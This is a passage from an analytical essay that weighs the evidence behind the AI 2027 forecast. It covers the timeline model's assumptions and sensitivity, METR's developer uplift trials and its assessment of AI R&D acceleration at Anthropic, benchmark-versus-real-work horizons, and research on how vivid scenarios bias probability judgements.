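These totals are only a guide, because the median of a sum of skewed estimates is higher than the sum of their medians. Even so, the forecasters nearly agree where they have data and differ by a factor of more than four where they have none. They differ most on how long it would take to get AI working without unit tests or other ready-made feedback. FutureSearch expected 18 months, Lifland 6 and Jurkovic 3.

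FutureSearch and Lifland used the same dates for RE-Bench, so their estimates of the gaps probably explain most of the difference between their medians in this model, 2032 and 2028 respectively. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, in which FutureSearch explains its reasoning, also roughly agrees with the RE-Bench forecast but argues that an AI that saturates the benchmark might still be very far from a superhuman coder in production.

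Lifland and Jurkovic deserve credit for publishing FutureSearch's 2032 figure beside their own, because it shows readers how much the answer depends on who chooses the values. But FutureSearch used the same model structure, so its figure isn't an independent check on the model, and an error in the structure would affect all the results. Only two of its forecasters estimated the gaps.

One objection to the structure is that people are bad at listing what a machine still lacks. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasters who start from a benchmark and add gaps have done poorly, because they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply on the same page says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general intelligence, but concedes that people once said about chess what forecasters now say about coding. The model does include time for gaps that nobody has thought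 of, which Jurkovic puts at 3 months, Lifland at 5.5 and FutureSearch at almost 15. If the objection is right, this estimate may be the most important number in the model, and it can't be obtained from any dataset.

A sensitivity analysis measures how much such choices matter by changing one input while holding the others fixed. After Lifland's revisions of May 2025, the two models gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. He said the chance would be significantly lower, though still above 10%, for somebody confident that time horizons don't grow superexponentially before AI starts speeding up research. People who disagree about the date can use this result to see which assumption to argue about, but not to settle who is right. A sensitivity analysis can also mislead if the analyst tries only a narrow range of values, as with the RE-Bench ceiling.

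### "Informed by" and "derived from"

A forecast is derived from research if the result follows from the inputs by a stated rule, so that anyone who changes an input can work out the new forecast. It is informed by research if the forecaster considered the research and then decided. AI 2027's front page claims only the second, but its long supplements could easily suggest the first. One reader said that most of the people outside AI research with whom he had discussed the scenario were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the story. He went on to say that they had not done so "in any meaningful sense". Kokotajlo called that false, and then talked to Lifland and reconstructed what each supplement had contributed:

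| Supplement | Part in the story, as Kokotajlo recalls it |
|---|---|
| Computing power | First version made in early 2024, with results copied directly into the story |
| AI goals | Early versions largely decided what the AIs want |
| Security | Confirmed that a theft of the model was likely and shaped the cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | Helped choose the milestones and the speed of research at each, but otherwise mostly a check |
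| Timelines | The date came from his own median and a crude early model, and the published model was mostly a check |

So the answer varies by supplement. The story's figures for computing power are close to derived, while its date is at most informed.

Commenting on titotal's critique, Thane, who had found AI 2027 rather ordinary, said his "not-very-charitably put" impression was that the authors had tuned the free parameters to support their intuitions. He gave those intuitions some weight because the authors were smart and had a good record. But he thought experienced people's sense that a date is about right was a completely different kind of evidence from a trend that continues independently of their judgement. When a curve is very sensitive to its parameters, he said, a forecaster who picks the ones that feel right might as well draw the curve by hand.

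Habryka replied that nobody should have expected a simple extrapolation. In his view, the authors began with general arguments that AI might soon be very important, wrote down concrete stories that seemed to follow, and checked whether the stories were coherent. He saw the timelines supplement as one more sanity check on whether their worldview obviously contradicted reasonable assumptions. Thane answered that such a check is easy to pass if you choose the function and its parameters yourself. He preferred METR's plain trend as evidence because it depends less on anyone's intuitions. Habryka thought the trend needs just as much interpretation, because METR's software tasks are well specified, often with the tests practically written, and other tasks, such as writing or graphic design, would give a very different curve.

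Lifland accepted much of Thane's criticism. He said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust. He also pointed out that the modelling had changed minds, and was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028.

That example supports both sides. The model affected what Kokotajlo believed, but the team kept the story's date despite a modest disagreement with the model. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Passing such a check is weak evidence for 2027 in particular, since 2028 or 2029 would have passed it too.

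Lifland was at first reluctant to add a prominent warning about the role of intuition because he worried that people would dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025 the supplement gained a note that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and that there isn't enough evidence to forecast such dates by extrapolation alone.

### A disputed citation

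Another critic made a more serious accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AI 2027 repeatedly cites papers that don't support its claims. The critic's example was a passage on iterated distillation and amplification, a training method with two steps. In amplification, developers get better answers out of a model by using more computation on each one, for instance by letting it think for longer. In distillation, they train a new model to give answers of that quality quickly and with less computation. Then they repeat both steps with the new model. In the scenario, the method is one of two breakthroughs in March 2027 that lead to Agent-3, the superhuman coder.

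The passage opens with the claim that "self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes before", with a link to a paper called *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The paper tests the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hand-coded algorithm replaces the human who is supposed to break each problem into smaller ones. According to the paper, the experiments shed no light on whether people could do this for real tasks, and a convincing demonstration is left to future work. The critic is right about this link. The paper is a fair source for the method, but it does not report even a minor success in general intelligence.

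The critic also treated the paper as evidence for the end of the passage, where the models of 2027 have become good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for the method to improve them at many tasks. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the link belongs to the first sentence and that the authors never offered it as support for the last. The commenter is right, since the last sentence is part of the story's account of 2027 and no paper available in 2025 could have reported it. One bad link also does not establish that AI 2027 does this repeatedly. The critic mentioned a second paper in the replies but did not analyse it, and promised a fuller review later.

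The post's more important criticism is that the passage doesn't explain how AI gets from problems with clear answers to work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The method had worked for years on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. The passage predicts that models will become good enough judges to replace that check. This may be right, but it is based on the authors' judgement, and the research linked around it is on the easier problem, where answers can be checked.

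## Whether benchmark trends match AI's performance in real work

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks whose results a computer can check. In AI 2027, AI that does well on such tasks becomes useful for real coding, this speeds up AI research, and faster research speeds up AI progress. Even if the trend in time horizons is sound, the scenario could fail at any of these steps.

A hypothetical example shows how a large gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain in AI progress. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. If the other 60% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 64% of the time, so the researcher works about 1.56 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of software progress varies with the square root of each, software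 improves 1.25 times as fast. Models also get better because companies train them on more chips. If that accounts for half of all progress and continues at its old rate, overall AI progress is (1.25 + 1)/2 = 1.125 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project concedes in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It now prefers to extrapolate the amount by which coding uplift exceeds 1. This avoids having to translate a benchmark into real work, but uplift is hard to measure.

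### The trial that found a slowdown

METR made the best-known measurement, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

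The tools are now long out of date, and people who know a codebase very well have less to gain from help than most. The finding about self-reports is still more relevant, because these developers were wrong about whether AI was speeding them up at all, and much of the later evidence on uplift consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest a speedup. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable.

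The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, or by 16%, but the trial would show no effect if the developer left out the tenth task.

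METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. Some participants also ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, which made their recorded hours hard to interpret. Even a perfect trial with these participants would not show how much AI helps AI researchers, who have to choose experiments and wait for results as well as write code. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR believes comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

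### What the companies count

AI companies publish figures from the workplaces that matter most to AI 2027, but they don't come from controlled comparisons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much code its engineers merge, meaning add to the company's shared code. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls on Slack in which staff estimated their own productivity. Anthropic also published a post in September 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a milestone that it calls an automated research intern. All four measures are self-reported:

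| Company | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Employees' estimates of how productive they are with its best internal model, compared with no AI | about 12 times in October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
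| OpenAI | Whether AI can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI says it reached this in September 2026 |

Anthropic itself calls the code figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since Claude writes much of the code and the count ignores quality. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind its figure for the share of research that Claude leads. OpenAI's milestone could be met with a lot of human help. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

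The staff polls are the most dramatic evidence and the least reliable. Their average doubled within a few months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave them very little weight, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

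### Measuring the pace of progress directly

In an 11-week study at Anthropic, METR researchers first asked how fast the models were improving, then what was causing it. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

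The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

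Unreleased models also raised the estimate. Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer internal models. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, and outsiders can't test them. Some of the acceleration may be real even though the public can't see it, but anyone trying to verify METR's number lacks some of the most important data points.

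The index also has the same problem as the first link, because it mostly covers tasks with checkable results. METR limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Two weeks later it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new tests of publicly available models, including tests on more open-ended work. Jurkovic, who co-wrote AI 2027's timelines forecast, is a co-author. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

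Those failures matter for AI 2027 because its AIs eventually have to decide which research is worth doing. The unreleased models may do better. METR also has reasons to think it might be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world impact.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A new training method can speed up AI progress for a while even if people do all the research, so faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight or curved trends better predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

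METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation. Anthropic's redactions make it harder to assess METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's McCandlish, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), argued that revealing what drives the speedup could show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers then have to trust METR on the question that matters most for AI 2027, and METR itself says they have to do so more than is ideal.

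In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tries to work out what the result implies. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Cotra reasons that if training compute and software efficiency each normally provide half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software efficiency has to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

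Cotra then assumes that research labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates an uplift of roughly ten times for Anthropic's researchers, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

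The calculation is very sensitive to the starting figure. If software normally provides half the growth, and AI's help to researchers causes the whole acceleration, the first two steps give:

| Speed of overall progress | Speed of software progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
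| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by any result in the table. Cotra points out that her tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report. But the method can give threefold or 25-fold, so it would have been compatible with almost any large number from the polls. The match therefore adds little evidence.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments because they will have more ideas to test. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.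 If computing power stays on its old path, labour has to rise 7.4-fold to triple the pace. If both rise together, tripling each is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the overall acceleration.

The difference matters for AI 2027 even if AI caused the extra spending by making it worthwhile. If each gain in research speed needs more chips, the process can go only as fast as the company can obtain them. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, including in experiment compute, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

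### The case for shorter forecasts

Lifland and others who moved their dates earlier after METR's report start from how surprising the result was. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on more computing power. If progress nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, they argue, some other input must have increased a great deal. They think AI's own work is the obvious candidate, given what the staff say and how much they use AI.

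AI may then speed up its own development. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic also seems to take the possibility seriously. It has defined a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

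In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz did not share the surprise, because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x when it released Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. He changed his views only slightly.

The report is decent evidence that AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that the speedup will reinforce itself. A one-year average can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the year. And because ideas get harder to find, even a large uplift might be just enough to hold progress at a new, steady rate, whereas AI 2027's forecast depends on the pace continuing to rise.

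### Sixteen minutes of real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from internal data at two other companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates on real internal tasks of different lengths, covering January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI updated its own in November. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

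Naam compares these with the horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon had doubled with every five points on the index. Extending that rule gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. Naam estimates that real work and the original AI 2027 scenario differ by a factor of more than 100.

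Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR rates at two and a half hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes. Naam knows this and argues that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, but his implied horizons are extrapolations. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, which is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The fair ratio is probably between 12 and 33, because OpenAI's latest models should do better than the one METR measured in the spring.

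The tasks also differ. METR needs self-contained tasks with a clear result, which Naam argues favours AI. The companies' data cover whatever tasks their researchers choose to give AI. If researchers give it harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate for one-hour tasks could stay flat even while AI gets much better. Researchers might also give it only the tasks they expect it to manage, which would make it look more capable than it is.

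Requiring 80% success magnifies the effect of small problems. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. It then has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, on four-hour tasks. Now suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the AI has to complete 94% of the feasible tasks (0.80/0.85), which means odds of 16 to 1. It can do that only on tasks of an hour or less. The AI is as capable as before, but its measured 80% horizon is a quarter as long. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he finds that the uncertainty about its size doesn't change his conclusions much. Still, it is hard to remove every difference between real requests and benchmark tasks.

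Human help may explain how Naam's data and METR's report can both be right. A time horizon measures work that AI completes alone. METR heard that Anthropic's research had sped up mainly because AI was assisting people, and that AI had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. A researcher who checks on an agent every 15 minutes and corrects its mistakes can save a lot of time, even if the agent would rarely finish a day's work alone. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against the idea that AI can already replace researchers than against the idea that it helps them.

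For AI 2027, the growth rate of time horizons in real work matters more than their present level. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work lags behind the benchmark by about 20 months and the scenario comes true late. AI 2027 also anticipated that real tasks might be harder than METR's, and Lifland's threshold of ten years of human work for a superhuman coder leaves some room for this. A widening gap would be far more damaging to the forecast, because the delay would grow without limit.

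Naam says that growth on benchmarks isn't reaching real work, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implies. This is his strongest argument, but it covers only four months, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the mix of tasks changed over that time. He is right that an 80% horizon on a chart is not the length of job a company can hand over, but it is too soon to say that benchmark growth isn't reaching real work.

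### Observations that would change the odds

Testing each new model on the same set of real research tasks would answer much of Naam's challenge. If the 80% horizon on those tasks doubled about every four months, the benchmarks would be tracking something useful, even if they overstate AI's ability in real work. If it grew slowly for a year while benchmark horizons kept doubling, that would be strong evidence against AI 2027's use of the benchmarks.

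Measuring uplift requires a controlled experiment with AI researchers. METR has suggested several fixes for the problems in its second trial, such as running short, better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, or assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout. A measured uplift of five or ten times would be much stronger evidence for the scenario's central mechanism than any poll. If the uplift were 1.5 times, AI's help to researchers could hardly have doubled the pace of progress, and most of the acceleration would need another explanation.

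Figures on how much computing power companies use for experiments would help distinguish Tadepalli's explanation from METR's. Confidence in AI 2027 should rise if progress keeps accelerating while this computing power grows at its old rate, and fall if the pace of progress closely follows the computing power used. Anthropic has these figures. McCandlish said in November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing, but did not say whether the analysis would include them.

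The estimate of 1.4 times for all developers should rise towards 2 if AI is speeding up research across the industry, and should stay low or fall if Anthropic was mainly catching up. If METR's researchers start using evaluations that an AI designed, AI will have begun to do a part of research that it could not do in November 2026.

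## Experiments on how detailed stories affect probability judgements

Trials and benchmarks can show whether AI is following the path that AI 2027 describes. But AI 2027 presents its claims as a vivid story full of motives and dates, which may change how likely those claims seem to readers. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, sometimes in professional forecasters and planners.

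### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the forecasters who were asked about it gave a probability more than three times as high. This is an instance of the conjunction fallacy. The same thing happened with a question about oil, and with one about floods that went to 245 students:

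| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The outcomes in the last row also differ slightly. The students who judged the outcome alone could count a flood anywhere in North America, which should have made their estimate higher.

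Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are to occur together. The first probability is higher, and judging it raises their estimate of the second. A reader of AI 2027 might think superintelligence is 70% likely to follow within a year of automated coding. That 70% could inflate the reader's estimate that both will happen by 2028, although the estimate should also allow for the chance that nobody automates coding by then.

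An added cause has the most effect when it is plausible but would not have come to mind anyway. The effect for oil was fairly small, perhaps because anyone who imagines a collapse in consumption already thinks of high prices. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share rose to 50% when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. A good scenario author supplies many motives of this kind, such as China's reason for stealing the American model in AI 2027.

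None of the forecasters in Istanbul saw both versions of a question, so none contradicted themselves. Perhaps the mention of Poland alerted some of them to a realistic route to a break in relations that the others had failed to imagine. If so, they were right to give a higher number. But a forecaster who learns of a new route should make the estimate for a break by *any* route at least as high as the estimate for that one. Similarly, AI 2027 may give a reader a good reason to think superintelligence more likely, but its particular story must still be less likely than superintelligence arriving somehow.

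### Wording and counting

The best-known example of the fallacy is about Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out. When people rated each statement separately, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The error rate fell to 57% when the simpler statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, and to 56% when people chose which statement to bet on. On the rating version, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

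Wording and training matter, but they don't remove the error. Expertise in the subject helped little. When practising physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, on average 91% ranked a pair of symptoms, one typical and one very unusual, above the unusual one alone. Sixty of the 62 who were asked said they had understood that a patient with a listed symptom could also have others.

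The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made a broader objection, which Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews. Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a large effect of this kind with a question about a health survey of men in British Columbia:

| Form of the question | People who gave the higher figure to "over 55 and has had a heart attack" than to "has had a heart attack" |
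|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many men are over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many are over 55 | 11% |

Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings. That seems the right balance, because the last row shows that people can mostly avoid the error and the first shows how often they make it without help. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to produce the error, so these percentages don't show how common it is in ordinary life. Still, people reading a scenario are in conditions much closer to the first row than to the last, because they read one connected story and have no reason to estimate each part separately.

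### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can also make people think it more likely. Earlier studies had found this effect when people explained how an event could happen, and psychologists attributed it to the causal links people invented while explaining. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, suspected that making the event easier to imagine was enough. Before the 1976 American presidential election, some of the 97 undergraduates in the experiment imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Each group became more likely to predict the result it had imagined, though neither had learned anything new about the election.

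Later experimenters found the same effect for events in people's own lives, such as winning a contest or being arrested. Imagining an event could also affect behaviour. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company offered it. Imagining an event repeatedly can make the effect stronger.

Repeatedly imagining a scenario is a bigger problem for its writers than for its readers. AI 2027 went through successive drafts and wargames, so the people who wrote it must have imagined an early takeoff far more often than any other future. Lifland's median for AGI moved several years earlier during that work. His research on timelines is a good explanation, but repeated imagining would have pushed him the same way, and nobody can separate the two effects. Kokotajlo's median moved later, so repeatedly imagining the story did not stop him from responding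 to the modelling.

### Listing the ways something can happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such effects. They propose that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death in an accident" covers the same cases as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. If s(H) is the support a person sees for a hypothesis H, and s(A) the support for its alternative A, the judged probability of H is:

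P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose a reader sees 2 units of support for superintelligence by 2030 and 8 for anything else, and so judges its probability to be 2/10, or 20%. A writer then describes several ways it could arrive, and the reader's support for it rises to 3. The judged probability is now 3/11, or 27%, even if the reader has learned nothing that should change the estimate. If another writer then describes the many ways it could fail to arrive, and support for the alternative rises from 8 to 12, the estimate returns to 20% (3/15).

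A study of 32 men with experience planning searches for missing people found this effect. Those who first considered five ways the missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who had thought through the possibilities inside it. In a real search, a planner who made this mistake might send the team to the wrong place.

The theory also predicts that the probabilities of three or more exclusive outcomes can add up to more than one. Suppose each of three outcomes has 4 units of support when someone thinks about it in detail. When judging one of them, the person lumps the other two together as "something else", which gets 6 units instead of 8. Each outcome then gets a probability of 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, and the three add up to 120%. With only two possible outcomes, the formula's probabilities add up to exactly one.

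In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described scenario exercises in which experts considered how various political futures might come about. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The exercises had a greater effect on "foxes", experts who draw on many different ideas, than on "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research. The exercises may have affected them more because they were more willing to take each story seriously, while hedgehogs could dismiss any story that didn't fit their theory.

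An expert whose probabilities for three outcomes are 50%, 40% and 40% can divide each by the total of 130% to get 38%, 31% and 31%. The numbers then add up to 100%, but this doesn't remove the bias if the expert has thought about one outcome in much more detail than the others, for example by reading AI 2027 and no rival scenario.

### Several scenarios instead of one

Many companies write several scenarios at a time, partly because they hope this will make planners less sure of any one forecast. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, tested the idea in two experiments. MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and gave wider confidence ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias against another. Because of the conjunction fallacy, people find each detailed story more convincing than they should, so a set of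 very different stories convinces them that a wide range of outcomes is possible.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found the opposite. Undergraduates forecast such things as world population and Chicago's murder rate decades ahead, and those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that had used none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker had no control group and that his students knew more about what they were forecasting than Kuhn and Sniezek's. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. The two studies also measured confidence differently, one by the width of a range and the other by how sure people felt about a single number.

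Phadnis and colleagues then ran three workshops with transport executives, government planners and other experts, who advised American agencies on what to build over the next 30 years. Each expert judged a list of investments before seeing any scenario, again after half a day on one scenario, and a third time after hearing about all of them. In one workshop, 70% of the judgements changed between the first and last rounds, but average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. Confidence also showed no overall change in another workshop.

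A single scenario moved judgements in a predictable direction. When experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if their group considered it useful in the group's scenario, and 69% were against it if the group considered it wasteful. Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so experts' earlier opinions are unlikely to explain this pattern. However, the group's verdict included each expert's own vote, so some agreement between the verdict and the experts' changes was built in. Experts who had been completely certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as average.

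In the third workshop, 27 experts each chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. After they had considered several scenarios, the share of choices that went to the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. This is the most encouraging result for scenario planning, since flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain. But the evidence is weaker than the statistical test suggests, because the test treated the 351 choices as independent when they came from only 27 people. None of the workshops had a control group either, so some of the changes may have happened because people rarely give the same answers twice.

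Adding an opposite scenario can even worsen people's judgement. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who saw both a best-case and a worst-case scenario made more extreme forecasts from each, and were more confident in them, than people who saw only one. In a related experiment on production planning, people given both kinds of scenario made worse decisions. They focused on whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the other. A reader who turns to AI 2027 after a strong METR result, and to a sceptic's scenario after a weak one, would make the same mistake.

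Presenting several scenarios therefore seems to help people consider other options more than it corrects their confidence. It at least keeps one story from getting all the attention, which is the danger when a single scenario becomes as famous as AI 2027.

### Does writing the details expose bad steps?

Kokotajlo claims that writing a story out can show either that it makes sense at every step or that it has plot holes. The experiments support the second half of this claim much more than the first. If an author finds two events in a story that can't both happen, the contradiction is real, however vividly the author has imagined them. But imagining and explaining an outcome would make each step seem to make sense even if the outcome were unlikely. So a plot hole is good evidence against a story, but failing to find one is only weak evidence for it.

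Authors also miss plot holes. When Kokotajlo wrote down his 2021 prediction about AI assistants and video games, he overlooked the cost of processing the video. A detail can fit the rest of a story and still conflict with a fact left out of it.

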